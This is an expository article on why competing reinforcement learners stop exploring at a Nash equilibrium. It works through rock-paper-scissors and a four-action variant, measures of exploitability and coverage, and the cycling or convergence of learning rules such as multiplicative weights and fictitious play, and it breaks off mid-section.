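# Why Competing Learners Stop Exploring at a Nash Equilibrium, and What a Designer Who Wants Coverage Can Do

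## What do equilibrium, exploration and coverage mean?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. When the agents compete, training tends to push them towards a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. An agent at equilibrium therefore has no reward to gain by trying something new. The designer, who sets the rules, the rewards and the training procedure, may still want the agents to try new moves, since an unused move could reveal a weakness or a better way to play. Coverage describes how much of a chosen space the agents visit, and how evenly.

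### Games and equilibria

In rock-paper-scissors two players choose an action at the same moment. A win pays +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. These are the payoffs to the player who picks the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The other player receives the same numbers with the signs reversed. Rock-paper-scissors is therefore a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses it as its first example of such a game. Chess, Go and two-player poker are also zero-sum. Rock-paper-scissors is also a cyclic (or non-transitive) game, because its strategies beat one another in a circle and none is best. A league table can mislead in cyclic games, since a player who always chooses rock will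 top any league made up mostly of scissors players.

A mixed strategy is a rule that picks among actions with fixed probabilities, and its support is the set of actions it plays with positive probability. For example, a player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has all three actions in the support. Against this player, paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25. Rock averages 0 and scissors averages −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy.

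Best responses need not be unique. Against an opponent who plays each action a third of the time, all three actions average exactly 0, and so does every mixture of them, including "always rock". This does not make "always rock" part of an equilibrium, because the opponent could then switch to paper and win every round. An equilibrium needs each strategy to be a best response to the other. Writing $\pi_i$ for player $i$'s strategy, $\pi_{-i}$ for everyone else's and $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff, the condition is

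$$u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

In rock-paper-scissors, the only pair of strategies that passes this test is for both players to choose uniformly at random. The concept goes back to Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may mix.

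In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that much against any opponent. In other games, equilibria can have different payoffs. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a coordination game in which two players each earn 10 if their actions match and nothing otherwise. Two of its equilibria are worth 10 to each player, but a third, in which both players choose by tossing a coin, is worth only 5. So in a coordination game, unlike in two-player poker, knowing that the agents reached an equilibrium is not enough to determine their expected payoffs.

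### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. It is the amount that a best-responding opponent can win from the strategy beyond the value of the game, which Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write as the value minus the worst-case payoff:

$$E(\pi_i) = v_i^* - \min_{\pi_{-i}} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

The value $v_i^*$ of rock-paper-scissors is 0, as in every symmetric two-player zero-sum game. *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) uses the same fact for larger games related to rock-paper-scissors. The rock-heavy player loses 0.25 a round to an opponent who always plays paper, so its exploitability is 0.25. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, and uniform play has an exploitability of 0.

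For a pair of strategies, some researchers add the two players' figures and others average them. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, a widely used library of games and learning algorithms, call the sum NashConv and use "exploitability" for the average. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) uses "exploitability" for the sum, so it helps to check which convention a paper uses before comparing numbers. For example, *GARIP* (2026) reports 1.999 on rock-paper-scissors for a simple gradient learner, one of those that never settle. The scale there runs to 2, so the result is about as bad as possible. Under either convention, the figure for a pair is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

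Measuring exploitability requires finding the best response, which is easy in a game with three actions but infeasible in no-limit poker, which has roughly $10^{160}$ decision points. Timbers and colleagues therefore train a second agent to beat the first and use its winnings to estimate the first agent's exploitability. Their small-game experiments show why ordinary match results are a weak substitute. They trained an agent with a standard learning algorithm for 100,000 games of Leduc poker, a toy version of the game, and it lost by an average of 0.72 a game to a program built to approximate equilibrium. Opponents tailored to it could have won far more, since its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player who acts at random.

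Exploitability is a narrow measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one particular line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. An exploitability of zero also doesn't show which parts of the game a strategy visits.

### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learner starts with no idea which actions are good. It acts, receives a reward and adjusts. One common method keeps a running estimate $Q(a)$ of what each action earns and, after each round, moves the estimate for the action just played a small step towards the reward $r$:

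$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r - Q(a)\bigr).$$

With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0, a first win with paper raises paper's estimate to 0.1, a second win raises it to 0.19, and a loss then lowers it to about 0.07. In games with many moves, the learner adds its estimate of the next position to the reward, so that a win also raises the estimates of the moves that prepared it. Other methods adjust the probabilities of the actions directly, using estimates only as an aid or not at all. The difference matters in cyclic games such as rock-paper-scissors, because a learner that always plays its highest-rated action cannot represent a mixed strategy and so cannot learn the equilibrium.

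Each agent tries to maximize its own expected return, which, as Lanctot and colleagues stress, depends on every other player's strategy as well as its own. If the opponent stays fixed, the game reduces to an ordinary single-agent problem with a stable answer. In self-play, where an agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself, the opponent changes as the agent learns. Self-play automatically supplies an opponent of roughly the right strength, but the agent practises only against opponents its own training produces. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) judges self-play by the worst case because nobody knows in advance whom the agent will face after training.

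### The usual devices for exploration

Exploration means trying actions or reaching states for the information they give, even when the agent does not currently judge them best. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, compares it to trying a new route to the supermarket when you already know one that works. The detour takes extra time today but may save time on every later trip. Exploration differs from the randomness of a mixed strategy, although the two can look identical to an observer. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability tries every action, but does so to be unpredictable and would continue even with nothing left to learn.

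The simplest way to explore is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent acts at random at a small rate $\varepsilon$. In Plaat's version with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent plays its best-rated action 90% of the time and a random other action the remaining 10%. In *OpenSpiel* the random draw includes the best-rated action, so with three actions the agent plays that one about 93% of the time and each of the others about 3%.

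Another device adds an entropy term to the objective. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a).$$

Entropy is 0 for a player who always does the same thing and largest, at $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, for uniform play over three actions. An agent that maximises $u_i + \tau H(\pi_i)$ gives up some payoff to stay random, and the weight $\tau$ sets how much. The best strategy under this objective plays each action with probability proportional to $e^{u(a)/\tau}$, where $u(a)$ is the action's expected payoff. Against the rock-heavy opponent, with $\tau = 0.25$, the agent plays about 67% paper, 24% rock and 9% scissors. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero, the best strategy approaches playing paper every time. This is the basic form of entropy regularisation, and it rewards randomness whether or not the agent has anything to learn from it.

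A count-based bonus is more selective. The learner receives, on top of the reward of the game,

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times it has already visited the action or state and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. This is an intrinsic reward, a payment for novelty that the training procedure adds and the game itself does not contain. With $\beta = 0.5$ the bonus is 0.5 after one visit and 0.05 after a hundred. Suppose that the learner has accurate estimates against the rock-heavy opponent and tries each action once to begin with. Scissors earns 0.5 less than paper, so the bonus pays for that single try and no more; rock trails by 0.25 and gets at most four.

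The bonus therefore shrinks automatically under its formula. The random-action rate and the entropy weight do not, but practitioners commonly reduce both during training, reasoning that an agent that has learned what it needs should stop giving up reward to explore. Plaat describes Q-learning, the best-known running-estimate method, as slowly reducing its random exploration. This is sensible for a single agent in a fixed environment, but each reduction works against a designer who wants coverage for its own sake.

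### Coverage, and two functions of the same behaviour

"Coverage" has a clear meaning only once the designer specifies what should be covered, and progress on one kind of coverage doesn't necessarily bring progress on another. In poker, the designer might count actions, checking whether the agent ever folds, calls and raises, or states, which are the combinations of cards and bets that play reaches. Coverage of strategies counts complete rules for how to play, so a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses uniformly at random uses every action but has only one strategy. Coverage of opponents counts the opponents an agent has faced, and an agent can face a thousand of them while playing the same way throughout. When one program searches for faults in another, the things to cover are test cases or attacks, and ten thousand variants of one trick may count as a single kind.

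Once the designer has divided the chosen space into $K$ cells, let $d(x)$ be the share of all visits that fall in cell $x$. One measure of coverage is the share of cells that receive at least a set fraction $\delta$ of the visits:

$$C_\delta = \frac{\text{number of cells with } d(x) \ge \delta}{K}.$$

The other is the entropy of the visit distribution, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1:

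$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_x d(x)\ln d(x).$$

Both depend on choices that the designer has to justify. The cells can be coarse or fine, but with $10^{160}$ decision points they need to be coarse. Full coverage is possible only if the threshold $\delta$ is at most $1/K$. The designer can count visits over the whole training run or only under the final strategies, and the two counts may differ greatly for learners that keep cycling.

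The two goals can now stand side by side. Player $i$ chooses its own strategy to solve

$$\max_{\pi_i}\; u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

while the designer chooses rules, rewards and a training procedure in the hope that the resulting strategies $\pi$ make

$$D(\pi) = \bar H(d_\pi)$$

large, where $d_\pi$ is the distribution of visits that those strategies produce. ($C_\delta$ can take the place of $\bar H$, and a designer who also wants strong play can subtract a multiple of exploitability.) Both $u_i$ and $D$ are functions of the same behaviour, and nothing forces them to peak in the same place. Here are four ways of playing against the rock-heavy opponent, with the player's own three actions as the cells and $\delta = 0.05$:

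| Strategy | Payoff per round | $C_{0.05}$ | $\bar H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 90% paper, 5% each of the others | 0.21 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Half rock, half paper | 0.125 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Uniform | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the table, payoff falls as entropy rises. The choice of measure matters for the middle rows, because a designer who needs a few samples of everything should prefer the second strategy, while one who needs attention spread evenly should prefer the third.

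Economists and biologists make a related distinction between what is best for each individual and what is best for the group. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) examines whether the exploration rates that two self-interested foragers adopt, when they split the reward at a shared site, also maximise their combined reward. Combined reward can't be used to compare ways of playing a zero-sum game, because the players' payoffs always add up to zero. A designer who prefers one way of playing to another has to express that preference in a separate function such as $D$.

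Plain rock-paper-scissors doesn't show the conflict between equilibrium and coverage. Its only equilibrium is uniform play, which also gives full coverage of actions on both measures, so it would satisfy a designer who cared only about covering actions. But if we add a fourth action, "well", which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper, equilibrium play no longer covers every action.

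## Why does an agent at equilibrium have no reason to try anything else?

The four-action game exists outside textbooks: in France it is *pierre, papier, ciseaux, puits*. These are the payoffs to the player who picks the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Well** | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

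Well never does worse than rock. The two earn the same against paper and scissors, and well earns more against rock and against well. Rock isn't useless, since it still beats scissors, but a player who wants to beat scissors can always use well instead. (All the figures for this game are plain arithmetic on the table, not experimental results.)

At equilibrium, both players choose paper, scissors and well a third of the time each and never choose rock. Against this opponent, each of those three actions wins, loses and draws equally often, so its average payoff is 0. Rock wins only when the opponent plays scissors and loses the rest of the time, so it averages −1/3.

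The game has no other equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy here must guarantee an average of at least 0 against every opponent. A player who chooses rock with probability $e$ averages $-e/3$ against the opponent just described, however the player divides the remaining probability, so $e$ must be 0. Among the other three actions, paper beats well, well beats scissors and scissors beats paper. This is the same structure as ordinary rock-paper-scissors, so the only equilibrium is to play each with probability 1/3.

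### No incentive

The same pattern holds in every finite game. A mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of what its actions earn:

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \sum_a \pi_i(a)\, u_i(a, \pi_{-i}).$$

All the actions in an equilibrium support must have the same expected payoff. If one had a lower payoff than the best available action, the player could raise the average by moving probability to the better action, so the original strategy would not be a best response (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001, *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*). Nash (1951) had already stated in *Non-Cooperative Games* that a player uses an action at equilibrium only if no other action has a higher expected payoff. An action outside the support therefore has an expected payoff no higher than the player's current one.

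"At most" allows a tie. Suppose the game had two identical wells. In one equilibrium, the agent would use only the first, although the second would give the same expected payoff. Game theorists call an equilibrium quasi-strict when it has no such unused best responses, and *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) uses the same definition. Brandl (2016) proves in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that if a two-player zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is quasi-strict. So when the equilibrium is unique, trying any unused action lowers the agent's expected payoff, as trying rock does.

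As in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player loses nothing by switching among the actions in the equilibrium mixture's support. A player who dropped scissors and alternated randomly between paper and well would still average 0 against an opponent playing the equilibrium mixture. The only deterrent is that the opponent could switch to paper and win an average of 0.5 a round. Osborne and Rubinstein, who are sceptical that players deliberately choose equilibrium mixtures, observe that people usually randomise to influence someone else. For example, a tax authority that audits at random wants taxpayers to know it does. A designer therefore can't rely on reward at equilibrium to preserve even the coverage that equilibrium play provides.

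### No learning signal

A learning program follows an update rule instead of comparing incentives directly, and that rule can fail to respond to an action that has become worth playing.

Policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities in the direction that raises expected reward, usually give each action a score $y(a)$ and play it with probability proportional to $e^{y(a)}$. This is the softmax function. For a learner that sees what every action would have earned, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write the update as

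$$y(a) \leftarrow y(a) + \eta\,\pi(a)\,\bigl[u(a) - \bar u\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar u$ is the average payoff of the current strategy. At the equilibrium of the four-action game, the bracket is zero for paper, scissors and well, because all three earn exactly the average. For rock the bracket is −1/3, but rock's probability is zero. Every score therefore stays where it is.

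A softmax learner can't reach that point, since its probabilities stay above zero at any finite time. Suppose it still plays rock 1% of the time and each of the other actions 33%, against an opponent fixed at equilibrium. Before multiplying by the step size, the update lowers rock's score by 0.0033 and raises each of the others by 0.0011. With rock at 0.1%, the changes are about a tenth as large, so the gradient moves the learner away from rock more and more slowly.

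How slowly rock's share falls depends on the learning method. In the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competing populations, an action's share changes at a rate equal to the share times the action's advantage over the average. Softmax gradient ascent in effect multiplies by the share a second time. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same softmax rule and notes that a variant called natural gradient ascent recovers the replicator equation exactly. If we measure time as step size times number of steps, rock takes about 7 units to fall from 1% to 0.1% under the replicator equation and about 2,000 under the softmax gradient, so it can remain a rare move for a long time.

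The same multiplication also slows recovery. Suppose the opponent switches to playing scissors every round while the learner plays rock 0.1% of the time. Rock and well now both win every round, but well's score rises by 0.33 and rock's by only 0.001. The learner shifts to well before rock's score has risen much, and then has little left to gain from rock.

Hennes and colleagues tested recovery in matching pennies, a two-action game in which their learner won if the coins matched and the opponent won if they differed. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so always choosing tails would have earned the learner an average of 0.2 a round. They measured regret, the gap between the total from always choosing tails and the learner's actual total. The softmax learner's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so its regret per round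 shrank in longer runs. They then gave the learner an extra action that always forfeits the round. This action doesn't change how to play well, but regret now grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so regret per round no longer shrank in longer runs.

The learner saw the payoffs of all its actions in this test, so missing data can't explain the slow recovery. By the time the opponent switched, the learner was playing tails so rarely that even a large advantage barely raised that action's score. Hedge, an older algorithm that adds up each action's payoffs without multiplying by its probability, kept its regret constant. The weakness is therefore in the softmax update, not in learning in general.

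In games with many positions, a further factor enters. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* (2022) writes the gradient for an action in a given state as proportional to the product

$$d(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;A(s,a),$$

where $d(s)$ measures how often play visits state $s$ and $A(s,a)$ is the action's advantage over the average there. The paper studies Markov potential games, a class in which a single function tracks what every player gains by deviating, but the same product appears for any softmax learner whose opponents hold still. If any factor is zero, so is the gradient. An excellent move in a position that play never reaches gets no signal at all.

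Most learners don't see what every action would have earned and have to find out by playing. When they learn from sampled actions, the update no longer carries the factor $\pi(a)$, so a rare action produces few updates, but each one is large. Against the equilibrium opponent, rock loses two times in three. It wins the other time, and the learner then becomes more likely to play it again. With the running estimate described earlier, a step size of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the learner's estimate for rock averages about −0.14 after five trials and −0.22 after ten, so the learner finds out from these trials that it should stop playing rock.

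### No randomness left

Once a learner estimates that rock is worse than another action, it tries rock again only through randomness that the designer builds in. Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner chooses among all four actions with equal probability when it acts at random. At a constant exploration rate of 0.1, it tries rock about 25,000 times in a million rounds. If the rate instead falls as $1/t$, where $t$ is the round number, random draws produce fewer than four tries on average over the same period, most of them near the start.

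Entropy regularisation fades in a similar way. With the opponent fixed at equilibrium and an entropy weight of $\tau$, the learner's best strategy gives rock the probability

$$\pi(\text{rock}) = \frac{e^{-1/(3\tau)}}{3 + e^{-1/(3\tau)}}.$$

This is about 1.2% at $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.04% at $\tau = 0.05$. At $\tau = 0.02$ it is about one in fifty million, so the agent has practically stopped playing rock long before the weight reaches zero.

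While the weight stays positive, every action keeps some probability. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves this for a single learner: as an action's probability approaches zero, the term $-\ln \pi(a)$ grows without limit and eventually outweighs any loss of reward. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) proves a similar result for competing learners, using a model of Q-learning in which each player has an exploration rate that works like $\tau$. If every player's rate is positive and every action starts with some probability, play in the zero-sum games it studies settles at a point where all actions remain in use. If all the rates are zero, the model reduces to the replicator equation and the guarantee no longer holds. Raising the rate later cannot restore an action whose probability is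 exactly zero, because the learning rule multiplies each change by the action's current probability.

Removing one of these causes may leave the others in place. Permanent randomness keeps the agent trying rock, but those trials still lose. Hedge responds quickly when an action improves, which doesn't help an action that never improves. A bonus for playing rock does change the incentive, at least while the bonus lasts.

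### The price of coverage

To cover every action, a player must sometimes choose rock, which loses an average of a third of a point per round against an equilibrium opponent. A player who chooses rock 5% of the time therefore loses about 167 points over 10,000 rounds. Uniform play over all four actions uses rock a quarter of the time and loses an average of 1/12 of a point per round.

An opponent who adapts can take more. Against uniform play, paper and well each win half the rounds and lose a quarter, so a best responder wins 1/4 a round, three times as much as the equilibrium player. The player can reduce this loss by rearranging the other actions. Suppose that the player includes rock with probability $e$ and takes that probability evenly from paper, scissors and well. A best responder then wins $e$ a round. If the player instead uses

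$$\text{paper } \tfrac{1+e}{3}, \quad \text{scissors } \tfrac{1-e}{3}, \quad \text{well } \tfrac{1}{3} - e,$$

with $e$ no larger than 1/3, a best responder wins only $e/3$. Well gives up exactly the probability that rock takes, which makes sense because both beat scissors. No strategy with the same share of rock can do better, since the equilibrium opponent already wins $e/3$ from all of them.

The table compares these options, using the player's four actions as the cells for coverage and the same threshold of 0.05 as before:

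| Strategy | Loss to equilibrium player | Loss to best responder | $C_{0.05}$ | $\bar H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 5% rock, others equal | 0.017 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 5% rock, others rearranged | 0.017 | 0.017 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 25% rock, others rearranged | 0.083 | 0.083 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Uniform | 0.083 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

A designer who only needs regular samples of every action can get them with a loss of less than two hundredths of a point per round. Sampling every action equally often loses fifteen times as much against a best responder. Even the smaller loss is enough to deter the player, because nothing in its objective offsets it.

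### When the argument doesn't apply

Equilibrium play covers every action in plain rock-paper-scissors, but Brandl's results suggest that the four-action game is not contrived, at least among symmetric zero-sum games, in which both players have the same actions and prospects. If such a game has a unique equilibrium, that equilibrium's support contains an odd number of actions. A four-action game of this kind therefore always leaves at least one action unplayed.

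Brandl also calculates how often each support occurs when the payoffs are random. For a broad family of distributions, including independent normal payoffs, every support with an odd number of actions is equally likely, with probability $2^{-(n-1)}$ in a game with $n$ actions. The average support contains half the actions. The probability of full coverage is 1/4 with three actions and about 1/1,000 with eleven. This suggests that full coverage at equilibrium is uncommon, although games that people design are not random draws, and the odd-number rule fails when the players' roles differ (the equilibrium of matching pennies uses both actions).

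Narrow play also appears in a simplified three-player poker game that Nash analysed, although the game was not designed to show it. Each player holds one card, high or low. Nash listed fourteen acts whose probabilities were not obvious in advance, such as opening with a low card or calling a particular opponent. At the game's only equilibrium, ten of the fourteen have probability zero. For example, the first player never opens with a low card. Because the game unfolds in stages, avoiding an act can also keep players from reaching the positions that would have followed it.

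The incentive argument assumes that the player knows the payoffs. A learner that doesn't yet know what rock earns has a selfish reason to try it. If rock turned out to earn 0.1 a round more than the alternatives, switching to it would make up for a loss of 1/3 within four rounds. But a learner can lose this reason to explore before it has seen every outcome. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a zero-sum game in which each player can cooperate or defect, and the learner has observed every combination except joint cooperation. The row player would keep cooperating only if joint cooperation gave it at least 0.5, but the column player would then lose at least 0.5 and would prefer to defect. Joint cooperation therefore can't be part of an equilibrium, whatever its payoff, and the paper treats trying it as wasted effort,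 though a designer who wanted to know what happens there would disagree.

The argument also assumes, as Nash's definition does, that the opponent's strategy is fixed. Against an opponent who learns, a run of rock might be worth the loss, because the opponent could respond by playing more paper and the player could then profit from scissors until the opponent readjusted. The equilibrium condition includes the loss from playing rock but not this later gain. The opponent may also never settle, since two learners in a cyclic game can keep circling the equilibrium.

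## Do competing learners in cyclic games reach equilibrium at all?

Competing learners in cyclic games often don't reach equilibrium. Under several standard learning rules, two learners circle the equilibrium or drift away from it, so they never quite reach the point where nothing new is worth trying. The gain in coverage is limited, because the learners mostly cycle through actions that equilibrium play would also have used.

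### Multiplicative weights

Hedge, the algorithm that recovered quickly in the matching-pennies test, also goes by the name multiplicative weights. After each round, the learner multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its payoff and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi'(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,e^{\eta u(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi(b)\,e^{\eta u(b)}.$$

As the step size $\eta$ shrinks, this rule approaches the replicator equation.

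Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself with a step size of 1, and starts with the rock-heavy mixture of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. As before, paper earns 0.25 against this mixture, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. One update changes the shares to about 0.49, 0.32 and 0.19. Rock and paper have both moved towards a third, but scissors has moved further away. The product of the three shares can be used to measure overall closeness to equilibrium. It peaks at 1/27, or about 0.0370, at equilibrium and is zero if any action disappears. The update lowers it from 0.03125 to about 0.0298.

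Later updates continue the trend. These are the rounds at which one action's share peaks, calculated directly from the rule:

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product | Exploitability | $\bar H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0313 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.0233 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.0110 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 14 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.0038 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
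| 20 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.0010 | 0.89 | 0.27 |

The agent responds sensibly to its opponent in every round, and after twenty rounds it is much easier to beat than when it started.

A short proof shows that the product can never rise. Multiplying the three updated shares together gives

$$\prod_a \pi'(a) = \frac{e^{\eta\,[u(\text{rock}) + u(\text{paper}) + u(\text{scissors})]}}{Z^3} \prod_a \pi(a).$$

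Whatever the opponent plays, one action wins, one loses and one draws, so the three payoffs add up to zero and the exponential equals 1. That leaves $Z$, the average of $e^{\eta u(a)}$ under the current mixture. By Jensen's inequality, $Z$ is at least $e$ raised to $\eta$ times the agent's average payoff. That payoff is 0 against its own copy, so $Z$ is at least 1. The product therefore falls unless all three actions earn the same payoff, which happens only at equilibrium.

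Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. Near equilibrium, each update multiplies the agent's distance from it by about $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2/3}$. With a step size of 0.1, the agent completes a loop in about 109 rounds and ends about 20% further from equilibrium than it started.

The same thing happens in many games other than rock-paper-scissors. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that in two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, meaning one that uses every action, multiplicative weights update moves play away from equilibrium and towards the boundary, where at least one action has probability zero. The proof also covers players with different or decreasing step sizes, related learning rules, and networks of more than two players. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*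 (Cheung, 2018) independently proves a version for constant step sizes of up to 1/4. For any threshold above zero, there is a round after which at least one probability is always below it.

Which action is rare can change over time. Cheung shows that if a two-player zero-sum game has a unique, fully mixed equilibrium and the step size is small enough, at least two probabilities keep falling almost to zero and recovering. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), strategies still diverge from equilibrium when the players draw actions at random and each player updates using what each of its actions would have earned against the opponent's draw.

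### Orbits and unstable equilibria

In the limit of infinitely small steps, the outward drift vanishes and the product of the shares stays constant. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that in this limit, almost every path in a two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Their result covers "follow the regularised leader", a family of rules in which a player picks the mixture with the highest total past payoff minus a penalty that favours mixing. An entropy penalty gives multiplicative weights, and a penalty on squared probabilities gives a form of gradient learning.

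These learners do well by the usual standard, average regret, which measures how far a player falls short of the best fixed action. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that each player's average regret shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, whatever the opponent does. In a zero-sum game, this makes the players' time-averaged play approach equilibrium, but their current strategies can keep circling. A researcher who plots only the averages would miss this.

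Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, extend the negative result to games that are not zero-sum. They prove that under this family of rules only a strict equilibrium can be asymptotically stable, meaning that learners that start nearby stay nearby and eventually converge to it. At a strict equilibrium every player has a single best response, so nobody mixes.

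The proof tracks the learners' scores, which are the running payoff totals for their actions. The rate at which a player's scores change depends on what the opponents are doing and not on the player's own scores, so learning can stretch or bend a cloud of possible starting scores but cannot change its volume. A fully mixed equilibrium therefore can't be stable, because it would have to draw a whole cloud of nearby starting points into one point, shrinking the volume to zero. (The full argument uses differences between scores, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect the strategy.) If an equilibrium mixes only some of the actions, the same reasoning applies to the game restricted to those actions. A strict equilibrium can be stable because the winning action's lead can grow forever, which lets the strategy converge even though the scores don't.

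This result complicates the premise that learners settle, and it doesn't help coverage. Earlier work cited by Flokas and colleagues had shown that strict equilibria are stable under several of these rules. So such learners reliably settle only at equilibria where each player uses one action and $\bar H$ is zero. The equilibrium of the four-action game, which covers three of the four actions, isn't one of them.

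The penalty in these rules stays the same size while payoff totals grow from round to round, so its influence fades. The entropy bonus described earlier is instead added to every round's reward, and it can make play settle.

### Learning rules that do converge

Fictitious play is an older rule, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player best-responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, write the update of the average strategy after $k$ rounds as

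$$\pi_{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\pi_k + \frac{1}{k+1}\,\pi_{\text{BR}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{BR}}$ is the best response to the opponent's average. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the convergence. Suppose the agent faces its own copy, starts with rock and sticks with its current action when two are tied. It plays rock once, then paper three times, scissors six times and rock nine times, with each run after that three rounds longer than the last. The hundredth run after the opening rock lasts 300 of the 15,151 rounds played by then, so one run barely changes the average. The averages approach one third each. But the agent plays a single action in each round, and an opponent who knew which one could win every time. The latest strategy is no closer to the equilibrium than the first,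 so a designer who wants the equilibrium has to store and deploy the average.

Optimistic updates can make the current strategy converge as well. Here the learner treats the latest change in payoffs as a forecast of the next one, replacing $u_t(a)$ in the multiplicative-weights rule with

$$2u_t(a) - u_{t-1}(a).$$

If the payoff for playing paper has just dropped from 0.3 to 0.2, the learner updates as though it were already 0.1. It starts to adjust its strategy before the opponent has finished moving, so play spirals inwards. Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, with a step size of 0.1, a loop again takes about 109 rounds, but the learner ends it about 17% closer to equilibrium than it started, whereas the ordinary rule would have left it 20% further away. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) proves convergence for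 another forward-looking variant in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. The distance to equilibrium falls at every step until play is close, and the strategies then converge.

*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) measures how far several learning methods end up from equilibrium, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In rock-paper-scissors, an optimistic gradient method reduced the average distance from about 0.075 to 0.000005. A plain evolution strategy, which makes random changes and moves towards those that score well, increased it from 0.079 to 0.088. LOLA, which accounts for how the opponent will learn, also finished further away than it started. In a version of the game with 100 actions, however, the optimistic method made no measurable progress within its budget. Fictitious play ended at 4.59 in that version,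 compared with 0.00002 with three actions, so its averages can take a very long time to get close to equilibrium even though they are guaranteed to converge.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that no known kind of algorithm, even a centralised one, can be expected to compute a Nash equilibrium efficiently in every game, so simple learning rules can't be expected to find one quickly in general. The equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is easy to calculate, however, and learners cycle in that game because of their update rule.

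### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Most games are neither pure cycles nor pure contests of skill. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show how to separate the two. Let $\phi(v, w)$ be agent $v$'s result against agent $w$, with positive numbers for wins. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating $f$ and the result is always the difference in ratings:

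$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

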